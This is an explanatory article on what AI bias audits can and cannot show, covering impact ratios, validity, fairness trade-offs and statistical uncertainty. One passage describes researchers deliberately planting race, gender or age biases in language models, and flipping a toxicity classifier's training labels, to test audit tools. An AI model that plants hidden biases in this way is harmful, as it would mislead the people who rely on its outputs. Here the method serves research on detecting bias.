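# What bias audits of AI systems can and cannot show: certification, vendor rankings and the limits of one monitoring period

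## What a bias audit measures and what people conclude from it

A bias audit is a structured test of whether an AI system's outputs or decisions differ between groups of people. The system may screen job applications, score borrowers, label online comments as toxic or answer questions. The groups are usually those covered by discrimination law, such as women and men, racial groups or age bands. An auditor chooses a metric, computes it for each group and reports the gap, or disparity. Deciding whether the disparity is unfair requires a further judgement, because groups of applicants can differ in experience, for instance, and people disagree about how much of a gap such differences justify.

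Companies audit their own AI systems, and outsiders audit them too. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 35 people who do or support this work and catalogues 390 tools for it. Internal auditors work within the organisation being audited, but separately from the team that built the product, and get better access and cooperation than external auditors. External auditors include journalists, academics, lawyers, campaigners and regulators, who typically work on their own initiative and often cannot see much of the product. Some audits are legally required, such as those New York City requires of employers that use certain automated hiring tools. The paper defines an audit tool as any software, service or framework that auditors use. A narrower definition is more useful for interpreting a result, in which the audit tool is the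 measuring instrument, such as a question set, a statistical test or a monitoring program.

### Three forms of audit

The most direct form of bias audit uses records of real decisions. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, describe an open-source program for such audits, which they built at the University of Chicago. The user uploads a system's decisions, chooses the attribute that divides people into groups, picks a reference group, and gets a report comparing the other groups with it. Some of the metrics need only the decisions. Error rates also require the actual outcomes, such as whether a person the system marked as likely to default did default. Saleiro and colleagues meant the program for developers choosing between models and for policymakers deciding whether to accept one, with repeat audits once the model is in use.

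Records have the great advantage of covering real people, but the groups in them differ in many ways at once. If the women who applied for a job had fewer years of experience on average than the men, a gap in the records reflects both the system's treatment of women and the make-up of the applicant pool.

Matched test cases deal with that problem. The auditor copies a résumé, changes only a cue to group membership, such as a first name, and submits both versions to the system. Nothing else differs, so a consistent gap in the answers must come from the cue. Researchers sent matched applications to human employers long before anyone tried the method on software. But a first name can hint at class and age as well as sex, and the invented applicants may look little like real applicants.

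Language models, the systems behind chatbots, don't make a single decision that auditors can record, so auditors often use a third form of audit, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten such instruments on the same ten leading models. Some instruments make the model choose between two candidates. Others let it write freely, test which person it thinks a pronoun refers to, or probe directly for a stereotype. Eight of the ten detected occupational gender bias. Two well-known direct probes now detect little because current models answer them neutrally.

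The direction of the bias also depended on the test format. The models mostly followed the stereotype in free writing and pronoun resolution but mostly went against it in forced choices, preferring the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions. A reader who saw results from only one type of format would get an incomplete and possibly misleading picture of the bias.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

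For decisions that let some people through and turn others away, the usual metrics are simple. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job through an automated tool. Fifty men and forty women advance. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the system selects, so the rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

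impact ratio for women = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The men's ratio is 1 by definition. If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, an auditor can count everyone who scores above the sample's median as selected and calculate the ratios the same way.

The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages a group. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, so it does not indicate adverse impact under the rule. If 39 of them had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78, which does. When there are several groups, each group's selection rate is divided by the highest group's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, and other agencies give an example in *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify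 and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). An employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios are 0.85 for Black applicants, 0.80 for Hispanic applicants and 0.75 for American Indian applicants, so only the ratio for American Indian applicants indicates adverse impact.

The same document says that the rule is "not intended as a legal definition", and its examples show that the rule can miss an adverse impact or flag one on too little evidence. If an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, and this rules out 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants, the pass rates are 90% and 96%. The ratio is about 0.94, so the rule does not flag the policy. Yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies would treat the policy as having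 an adverse impact. The result therefore depends heavily on whether one compares pass rates or rejection rates. An employer who hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.67, which the rule does flag, but the agencies would draw no conclusion from four hires.

A finding of adverse impact does not settle whether anyone broke the law. Under the guidelines published by the EEOC (2024), an employer may respond by showing that the selection procedure is a valid predictor of job performance. A ratio above 0.8 also does not protect an employer from liability, because other evidence can show unlawful discrimination whatever the size of the gap.

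The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department told the EEOC that the guidelines containing the rule are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race, according to the department's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*. The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still face liability for unequal outcomes, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC nevertheless plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines. In July the National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027. In October the proposal was at the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

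Auditors can keep computing impact ratios whatever happens to the guidelines, but the EEOC's endorsement of 0.8 as the threshold may disappear. That threshold was always a choice. In Aequitas, the user picks a value τ, and the program accepts any disparity between τ and 1/τ. At τ = 0.8, the accepted range is 0.8 to 1.25.

### Two things called an audit benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that lets people score different things in the same way. In bias auditing, one kind of benchmark scores AI systems for bias, as the question sets that Guey and colleagues collected do. The other kind scores audit tools on how well they find bias, so its builders need systems whose bias they already know.

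Researchers usually get such systems by making them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of 163 language models with a planted bias concerning race, gender or age. A "model organism" here is a model that researchers have given a known fault in order to study it, much as biologists breed mice with a known disease. An auditing agent then tried to recover the planted bias by questioning the model and by using tools that expose its internal workings. The results depended on the bias. All three internal methods helped the agent recover racial bias, but one of them, steering, lowered the recovery score for age bias by 0.21.

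*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) takes a similar approach to a program that scores comments for toxicity. The researchers flipped some of the toxicity labels in its training data, at different rates for different identity groups, so that the program learned to treat the groups differently. The audit methods then had to estimate the resulting gap in AUC using a limited number of queries from a pool of about 50,000 comments. AUC is the chance that the program ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Because the trained program always gives the same comment the same score, the researchers could check each estimate against a fixed true answer.

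A good score on this second kind of benchmark describes the tool's performance, not the fairness of the products it audits. If a tool recovers 90% of planted biases, a vendor of hiring software might advertise its product as "audited with a 90% accurate tool". The 90% describes the tool's record on other models, which researchers had deliberately biased. The vendor could make the same claim whether its product had a large disparity or none. To learn anything about the product, one has to see the tool's results on that product. Even then, the 90% is only a guide to how far to trust those results, and a loose one if the planted biases were about race and the concern is age.

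### Five claims people draw from a result

Suppose that the 200 applicants in the earlier example all applied for one sales job in March, and that an auditor publishes the women's ratio of 0.8. Readers may take any of five claims from it. They are in rising order of demand:

1. There is a disparity here.
2. It has this size and this direction.
3. It holds for the whole deployment.
4. System A is less biased than system B.
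5. This system is fair.

An auditor who reports a disparity needs the counts and some reason to think that chance did not produce them. Putting its size at 0.8 requires enough applicants for a precise estimate and a metric that measures what people care about. Guey and colleagues think a single audit can detect bias and estimate its direction, provided that nobody generalizes the estimate beyond the way that audit posed the question.

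A claim about the whole deployment also covers people outside the sample, such as those who applied in April, applied for warehouse jobs or left the sex field blank. The target population consists of everyone the claim covers, the decisions made about them and the period in question. The March figures describe that population only to the extent that the March sample resembles the rest of it.

Comparing vendors' tools requires still more evidence. If a rival's tool has a better ratio, say 0.9, among another employer's applicants, the difference could come from the tool, but it could equally come from the jobs, the applicants or the share of people who advance. Testing both systems on identical questions removes those differences, but Guey and colleagues, who tested models this way, concluded that no single audit supports ranking one model against another. The older EEOC guidelines on testing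 people draw a similar distinction, since evidence good enough to justify a job test as a pass/fail screen may not justify using the same test to rank candidates.

"This system is fair" is the hardest claim to support, partly because it covers every group and use that the auditor did not test, and partly because fairness has several definitions that can conflict. Suppose a lending tool assesses two groups of 100 borrowers, and 50 people in the first group will default but only 20 in the second. In each group, the tool catches 80% of the defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags really are defaulters. But in the first group it flags 40 defaulters and 10 of the 50 reliable borrowers, or 20% of them. In the second it flags 16 defaulters and 4 of the 80 reliable borrowers, or 5%. A reliable borrower in the first group is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Saleiro and colleagues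 summarise the general result that if a risk score is equally trustworthy for two groups with different true rates, the rates of wrong flags and missed cases cannot both be equal across the groups. An audit can inform the decision about which kind of equality matters, but someone still has to make it.

People still ask for the last two claims, for good reasons. A buyer with three bids has to pick one, and learning that each product has some disparity under some conditions doesn't help much. US guidelines have directed employers to compare selection procedures and, where two serve equally well, to use the one with less adverse impact. Regulators have limited staff and would like a pass-or-fail threshold. Vendors who have spent money on reducing a disparity reasonably want credit for it.

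People can easily conclude more from an audit than the evidence supports. New York City's audit law requires only that employers publish the figures and sets no pass mark, but when it took effect, news outlets wrote that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", as Gerchick and colleagues recount. Ojewale and colleagues call this kind of false assurance "audit washing" and consider internal audits especially open to it. A vendor that wants credit for an audit without that risk can publish an evaluation card, a short document that explains how the test worked and which conclusions its results support.

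## Stating the claim before judging the evidence

Whether the March audit is valid depends on which of the five claims a reader draws from its ratio of 0.8. The evidence may be good enough to support "women advanced less often than men in March" but far too thin to support "this tool is fair". Specialists in testing define validity as the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues quote that sentence in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) and build on it a framework for judging claims about AI systems.

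Some theorists disagree and treat validity as a property of the instrument. On their view, a thermometer is valid because changes in temperature cause its reading to change. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, think the two views are compatible. But tying validity to interpretation is more practical for judging a vendor's claim, because a vendor can cite a good instrument in support of a claim that goes well beyond what it measures.

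### From a score to a decision

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, turned this view into a method. Anyone who wants to use a score writes out the chain of inferences from the score to the conclusion and the assumptions each inference needs, then looks for evidence on whether those assumptions hold. In a bias audit, the chain usually includes a claim about a construct, the abstract property the test is meant to measure, such as bias against women. The chain for the March audit has four steps.

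| Step | What it assumes | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| From individual records to the result for the sample | The records show correctly who advanced and who belongs to which group | Duplicate applications, or software that guessed applicants' sex from their names |
| From the sample to the target population | The sample resembles the population, is large enough and played no part in building the tool | Seasonal hiring, few applicants, or a vendor that tuned the tool on the same cases |
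| From the population to the construct | The ratio reflects how the tool treats women | More experience among the men who applied |
| From the construct to a decision | Acting on the result serves its purpose, is fair to subgroups and has no bad side effects | An employer that drops the tool and goes back to a more biased manual process |

The conditions for reaching the population and the decision come from Freiesleben and Zezulka, who adapted Kane's account to tests of machine-learning models. Kane compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge, where one failing span stops anyone from crossing, so effort should go into the weakest inference. This is usually the inference to the construct when an audit uses records of real decisions, and the inference to the target population when it uses matched résumés.

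The last step needs its own evidence even when the earlier steps are sound. An employer might establish that a tool disadvantages women and still be right to keep it for now, if the recruiters who would replace it disadvantage women more.

### What kind of claim it is

Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether a claim is about a criterion, such as the share of women who advance, which can be measured directly, or about a construct, which can't be. The further the claim is from what was measured, the more evidence it needs. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers based on the same framework, reduces it to three questions: what is the claim, what did the test cover, and do the two match?

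The framework distinguishes five kinds of validity, which are easiest to see in a question set that tests a model for gender bias in hiring advice:

- **Content validity** is about coverage. A set that asks only about nurses and engineers leaves out most jobs.
- **External validity** is about whether the result holds in other settings, such as with longer résumés.
- **Criterion validity** is about whether the score predicts something else that people can measure, such as the impact ratio among real applicants.
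- **Construct validity** is about whether the set measures gender bias and nothing else. Its parts should fit together as the theory of the construct predicts, and its scores should agree with other measures of gender bias and not with measures of unrelated things, such as a model's tendency to refuse questions.
- **Consequential validity** is about what happens when people act on the score.

Every claim needs content and external validity, and these matter most when the claim is about what the auditor measured. Criterion validity becomes the main issue when the auditor measures one thing and makes a claim about another measurable thing, and construct validity when the claim is about bias itself. An older view treats all of these as aspects of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues keep them separate because a test can be useful without a settled theory behind it. If a question set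 reliably predicted impact ratios among real applicants, an employer could use it to screen products even if nobody agreed on what "gender bias" meant.

That kind of prediction can fail badly. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism and racism in people. The scores looked sensible, because models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. Then 16 of the models wrote reference letters for men and women, which the researchers checked for gender-stereotyped words, and recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to large US cities. Models with lower sexism and racism scores tended to behave worse on these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, got a low sexism score but filled its letters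 for women with praise for their warmth.

Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. The study used only one task for each kind of bias, and counting words is a crude measure of sexism in a letter, so some of the mismatch between the questionnaire scores and the task results may come from the tasks. Even so, the questionnaire scores could not support a claim that a model writes fair letters.

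Many tests are flawed before anyone compares them with behaviour, because their builders never define what the tests should measure. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) observes that AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad idea to a measuring instrument. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) summarises a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or none at all.

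### Cutting the claim down to the evidence

When the evidence is too weak to support a claim, one can collect more evidence or claim less. Freiesleben and Zezulka include the second option in a four-step procedure: define the intended inference, specify the conditions under which it would be valid, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. The procedure then repeats with the narrower inference.

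Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this approach to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to measure progress in image recognition. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. When other researchers rebuilt the test with new photographs, the models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore give up the claim that the absolute error rates hold for image recognition in general, but keep the claim about which models are better.

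Guey and colleagues concluded that the ranking is the claim to give up in bias audits, so the same retreat would be a mistake there. Which part of a claim can be kept depends on the evidence in that field and can't be inferred from another.

### Two sound steps can give an unsound conclusion

Evidence about AI products often combines separate tests, such as a vendor's test of the model and a customer's test of its own staff. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, shows how combining such results can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos that a research application drafts. The reviewed memos could still be unreliable. If the application omits a decisive precedent from 20% of memos, and the lawyers don't search for missing precedents,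 then a fifth of the final memos are defective. Both test results remain true because neither study measured omissions.

Reynolds recommends writing down five things for each study: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If the end of one study differs from the start of the next on any of these, the argument needs more evidence to connect the two.

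The studies can match on all five and still mislead. In an invented hiring case, a tool wrongly rejects 50 of 500 qualified women and 50 of 500 qualified men, so its error rates are equal. A second study of the same people finds that recruiters who review the rejections reverse 90 of the 100. Someone who knows only these two results would probably conclude that the whole process treats qualified women and men alike. But the recruiters might have reversed the rejections of 49 men and 41 women, leaving one qualified man and nine qualified women rejected. The conclusion depends on the separate reversal rates for women and men, which the 90% average does not show.

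Kane's account arguably covers this already, since a complete argument would list the assumption that review works equally well for both groups. Reynolds accepts this and sees the contribution as a way to find such assumptions when different organisations produced the evidence. An employer can also avoid the problem by measuring the final outcomes for its own applicants. That would support a claim about its own hiring process but wouldn't show that the vendor's broader claim was true.

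### Why "fair" is not yet a claim

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. A tool that selects exactly the qualified people makes no errors in either group. Its selection rates are 0.5 and 0.2, so its impact ratio is 0.4, half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

Now suppose the employer wants equal selection rates and still has 70 places, so the tool must select 35 people from each group. Even if it identifies qualified people perfectly, it has to reject 15 of the 50 qualified people in group A, or 30%, and none of those in group B. It also has to select 15 of the 80 unqualified people in group B, or about 19%, and none of those in group A. The impact ratio is now perfect, but the error rates are unequal. People who disagree about which of the two tools is fair are using different definitions of fairness,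 so more data won't settle their disagreement.

The conflict is general. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of its qualified people whom the tool selects, and *f* the share of its unqualified people whom the tool selects. Then:

selection rate = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the selection rates differ by (*t* − *f*)(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>). That difference is zero only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if *t* = *f*, meaning the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

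Two well-known theorems cover other definitions. Alexandra Chouldechova's result, from 2017, concerns yes-or-no decisions. Let *v* be the share of the selected people who are qualified. Simple counting gives:

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

If *v* and *t* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, then *f* must also differ, unless the tool selects no unqualified people or no qualified people. The borrowers in the previous section are an example, with "will default" in place of "qualified". The two groups had the same *v* and *t* but different *f*.

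Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem in 2016 for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions. The probabilities should be accurate within each group, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 are qualified. Qualified people should have the same average score, *y*, in both groups, and so should unqualified people, *x*. Accuracy implies that a group's average score equals its share of qualified people, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to:

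(1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*)

When *p* differs between the groups, the same *x* and *y* can satisfy this for both only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. So all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal shares of qualified people. Approximate equality does not remove the conflict, since the paper also shows that the conditions can nearly hold only when one of those two special cases nearly does.

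Fairness is still possible, because a tool can meet any one of these definitions. The choice among them depends partly on how far one trusts the data on who is qualified. If past managers underrated people in group B, the true number of qualified people there may be well above 20, and a tool that copies the managers' judgements will appear to make no errors. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) cites a study of age discrimination in which classifiers that looked unbiased had an absolute disparity of 10% once the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data. Selection rates don't depend on such labels, which is a strong argument for the impact ratio. But an employer can get a perfect ratio without assessing anyone's qualifications, for example by selecting the same share of each group at random.

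### A tool that looks unbiased because it cannot judge

A tool with *t* = *f* passes on both selection rates and error rates, and Webster found a real system that came close to *t* = *f*. In mid-2025 Webster tested the free versions of eight AI platforms, covering 13 model variants, with three invented résumés for a finance director, a human resources manager and a senior vice-president in fraud prevention. Three experienced recruiters confirmed that the résumés were a strong, a moderate and a weak fit for the jobs. Webster made 18 versions of each résumé, each with a different name, to suggest Black, Hispanic and White women and men. Webster submitted every version three times in fresh chats and asked for a rating from 1 to 100, using a version without a name as the baseline.

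The names did not shift the ratings in a common direction. Gemini's fast model rated the weak résumé between 8 and 24 points lower with a name than without one, whichever group the name suggested. Le Chat's fast model rated the human resources résumé about 6 points lower when it had a White man's name. Grok's fast model showed no difference from the baseline for any group on two of the three résumés, so an auditor who had tested only those two would have had nothing to report against it. On the third, the differences were less than 5 points.

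Webster then submitted the nameless résumés for jobs they didn't match. For the human resources job, ChatGPT's fast model gave the matching résumé 83, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. Grok's fast model gave them 92, 92 and 89. Across all pairings, whether the résumé matched the job explained 79% of the variation in ChatGPT's ratings and none in Grok's.

In a further test, Grok's fast model rated the résumé of a service worker with no finance experience 15 for the finance director's job. When Webster added financial terms to a similar résumé, including a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital, the rating rose to 92. So the model did not give everyone the same score. It appears to have responded to vocabulary and largely ignored experience, and changing a name barely changes a résumé's vocabulary.

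Gemini's fast model had some of the largest name effects in the study, yet it handled the financial terms correctly. A model can evidently do well on either competence or bias and badly on the other, which is why Webster wants audits to measure both. The study covered three office jobs, one prompt and consumer chatbots that newer models have since replaced, so its figures can't be applied to the hiring products on sale now. The tests are cheap, though, and an auditor can run them on any screening tool.

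The claim that "the name made no difference to the rating" was true of Grok on those two résumés. A regulator who cares only about discrimination could reasonably argue that a tool which judges everyone equally badly does not discriminate. But Grok barely assessed the candidates, so the result did not show that it assessed them fairly.

### Rewriting "our model is unbiased"

*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* (2024) offers a template for stating what a test measures: the amount of a concept in a population of instances. "Our model is unbiased" gives no population and leaves the concept undefined, and the amount it implies is zero, which no finite test can establish. A usable version might read:

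> Among people who apply for the company's US sales jobs between January and June 2027 and state their sex, version 3.1 of the screening tool, with its cut-off at 70, will advance qualified women and qualified men at rates no more than 5 percentage points apart.

The metric is the share of qualified applicants who advance, the groups are women and men, and the tolerance is 5 points. A note would have to define "qualified", perhaps as judged by two recruiters who apply written requirements without seeing the applicant's name or the tool's score. Given Webster's results, it would be sensible to add a second claim, that the tool advances qualified applicants far more often than unqualified ones.

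This version of the claim doesn't guarantee an impact ratio above 0.8, and it doesn't cover warehouse jobs, racial groups, version 3.2 or people who leave the sex field blank. Even so, the vendor may not be able to make it, because only the employer can see who applies and whom the recruiters consider qualified. The vendor can use its own tests to support a narrower claim, for example that changing the name on 2,000 matched résumés moved the average score by less than a point.

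The company should fix the tolerance and the rule for judging the result before anyone sees the data. Under such a rule, Reynolds allows for the evidence to support the claim, defeat it or leave it unresolved. If only 30 qualified women apply in those six months, a 5-point gap amounts to one or two people, and the claim will almost certainly stay unresolved.

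## Separating a real disparity from noise and from the choice of test

In the March audit, 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advanced, so the impact ratio was 0.8. That figure is exact for March, but it is less certain as a measure of how the tool treats applicants in general, because another 200 applicants could have produced a different ratio. If three more women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.86, and if three fewer had, 0.74. Generalising from the 0.8 therefore requires an estimate of how much the ratio could vary by chance.

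### How precise an impact ratio is

The usual calculation works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, because chance errors are more symmetrical on that scale. Suppose *n*<sub>W</sub> women apply and a share *p*<sub>W</sub> of them advance, and likewise for men. The standard error of the log ratio, which is the typical size of the chance error, is approximately:

SE = √[(1 − *p*<sub>W</sub>)/(*n*<sub>W</sub>*p*<sub>W</sub>) + (1 − *p*<sub>M</sub>)/(*n*<sub>M</sub>*p*<sub>M</sub>)]

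For the March audit, the standard error is √(0.6/40 + 0.5/50) = √0.025, or about 0.158. The log of 0.8 is −0.223. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives −0.533 and 0.087, which convert back to a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 1.09 for the ratio. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true ratio.

So the March figures are consistent with a tool that advances women at barely three-fifths of the men's rate and with one that slightly favours women. They can't show whether the tool disadvantages women beyond this sample.

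Now suppose that 10,000 women and 10,000 men had applied, with the same selection rates as before. The standard error falls to a tenth of its earlier value, and the interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.83. Chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the disparity, and an auditor can state its size fairly precisely. But the interval still includes 0.8, so even 20,000 applicants are not enough to establish whether the true ratio is above or below the four-fifths threshold. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many applicants, and if the true ratio is exactly 0.8, no sample will be large enough to resolve the question.

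The formula assumes that applicants are independent of one another and resemble the people the claim covers. If some of the 200 applications came from the same person, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A conventional significance test calculates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would turn up if there were no disparity. For the March figures, that is about 16% of the time, often enough that the vendor could truthfully report "no statistically significant disparity". A buyer might well take that for a clean result, though the data fit a ratio of 0.6 about as well as they fit a ratio of 1. The fewer people a vendor tests, the easier it is to get this result. With enough records, even gaps too small for anyone to care about become statistically significant.

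Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, reverse the burden of proof. They borrow a method called equivalence testing from drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to show that two products perform almost identically and can't simply fail to find a difference. The auditor fixes a tolerance before seeing the data, calculates a 90% confidence interval and gives one of three verdicts:

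- **Pass**, if the whole interval lies inside the tolerance.
- **Fail**, if the whole interval lies outside it.
- **Inconclusive**, if the interval crosses the edge. Huang and Hooker call this "insufficient information". It does not count as a pass, and the auditor should collect more data or follow an escalation procedure agreed in advance.

If the auditor always divides the women's rate by the men's, a ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 passes the four-fifths rule. The table applies the rule to invented results.

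| Women who advance | Men who advance | Ratio | 90% interval | Significant at 5%? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.62 to 1.04 | No | Inconclusive |
| 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 to 1.26 | No | Inconclusive |
| 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.58 | Yes | Fail |
| 4,000 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.82 | Yes | Inconclusive |
| 4,500 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.92 | Yes | Pass |

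In the second row, an employer with identical selection rates does not pass because 100 people per group are enough to expose a severe disparity but too few to rule out a moderate one. Huang and Hooker give a formula for planning the sample size. By their formula, if the true selection rates are 0.45 and 0.5, a ratio of 0.9, an audit needs about 990 women and 990 men to have an 80% chance of a pass.

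A small employer that will never see that many applicants can never pass, however fair its tool is, but an inconclusive verdict is not a finding against it. A vendor can pool the applicants of many employers, but then the result applies to the pool as a whole and not to any one employer. Huang and Hooker think the firm should carry the burden because it controls the system.

Huang and Hooker tried the protocol on car insurance quotes that ProPublica, a news organisation, published in 2017. The quotes came from 34 insurers in Illinois, covered 923 zip codes and were all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a clean record. After adjusting for the state's figures on local risk and for whether the zip code was in Chicago, they found that drivers in mostly non-white zip codes would pay between 9% and 43% more, or $34 to $158 a year, and that all 34 insurers failed.

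Some insurers failed only because of the tolerance chosen. Huang and Hooker required each insurer to meet both the four-fifths tolerance and a 5% limit on the price gap, taken from a Colorado proposal. At Garrison, the insurer with the smallest gap, prices in mostly non-white zip codes were about 8% to 11% higher, which meets the four-fifths tolerance but exceeds the 5% limit.

The results also depended on the statistical formula. Huang and Hooker tested for proxy discrimination, in which a permitted factor such as local risk partly stands in for race. The test fits a model of prices with and without the racial make-up of the zip code, and checks how much the weight on local risk changes. The usual formula treats the two weights as independent even though both come from the same prices, so it greatly overstates the uncertainty in the change. The change was not statistically significant for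 any of the 34 insurers under that formula, but it was significant for all of them under a corrected one. For 16, it also exceeded the 10% threshold Huang and Hooker had set for a flag. The data are old and cover one type of driver, and the insurers may have had legitimate reasons for some of the gap, so the study is better evidence about the tests than about the companies.

### Declaring a violation and screening for one

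A regulator about to fine a company wants to be nearly certain that the disparity exceeds the tolerance, while a company checking its own product would rather investigate a few false alarms than miss a real disparity. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops separate tests for these purposes, called violation certification and sensitivity screening respectively.

The certification test limits the chance of a false declaration to a set level, such as 5%, for every disparity within the tolerance. A false declaration is most likely when the disparity is exactly at the tolerance, so Tang and colleagues set the test's threshold for that case. False declarations are then very rare in large samples when the disparity is well inside the tolerance. The screening tests give up this guarantee at the edge of the tolerance so that they are more likely to catch disparities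 just beyond it.

Tang and colleagues simulated audits of 1,000 people divided into 26 groups. When every group's disparity was exactly at the tolerance, the certification test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of the audits, and the more sensitive of the two screening tests did so in 90%. When half the groups had a disparity of twice the tolerance, that screening test found 58% of them and the certification test found 19%. About 16% of the screening test's flags were false, compared with 4% for the certification test. A flag from the screening test is therefore a good reason to investigate, but weak grounds for punishing anyone.

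Tang and colleagues also analysed COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They compared how often Black and white defendants reoffended among 2,174 whom the program had rated as higher risk. The rating was correct more often for Black defendants, by at least 2.5 percentage points at 90% confidence. This certifies a violation if the tolerance is 1 point, but not if it is 3 points. An auditor who chooses the tolerance after seeing the result can therefore determine whether the audit certifies a violation.

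The 3-point result is not a pass either, because the 2.5 points are a lower limit and the true disparity could be well above 3. To pass COMPAS, an auditor would need an upper limit below the tolerance.

### When a system disagrees with itself

In the hiring example, chance enters through who happens to apply. Language models add another source of chance because they usually generate words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently on a second try. If an auditor changes a patient's race and the model recommends a different treatment, the auditor doesn't know whether the answer would have changed anyway.

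*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in clinical agents, which are language models that work through a patient's care in several steps. The researchers' program, FairMedAgent, gives the model an invented patient. The model judges how urgent the case is, orders tests, receives fixed results, reassesses the patient, prescribes and writes up the case. The researchers recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid.

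Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 patients through the main model ten times each without changing a word. Ten runs give 45 pairs of answers, so the 16 patients and six decisions produced 4,320 comparisons. The model's decision differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%, a rate they call the instability floor. It ranged from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. They had given the model no criteria for that last decision, so some of the variation may come from a vague question. In 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision, the model gave the same answer all ten times.

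Floors ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across the six models the researchers tested. The two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest floors, so an auditor can't estimate a model's floor from its size or from another product's floor.

Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, reduces this noise but doesn't always eliminate it. At temperature zero, a model should always pick its most likely next word. Three of the four models that ran on the researchers' own computer stopped disagreeing with themselves at that setting, but the fourth still did so in 2.7% of comparisons, and a model on an outside company's servers did so in 2.3%. If a product normally runs with some randomness, setting its temperature to zero also changes the system being tested, so the results can misrepresent what patients would experience. Taking a majority vote over five runs cut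 the main model's rate of self-disagreement from 8.7% to 5.3%, but this changes the system too.

A small pilot shows how easily noise can be mistaken for bias. With four patients, the model changed 5 of 24 decisions when the researchers changed nothing, and 6 when they described the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Without the baseline figure, the 6 changes would have looked like a serious finding. The researchers claim no demographic disparity, and they later discovered that one prompt in the baseline runs was worded differently, which spoiled some of the comparisons.

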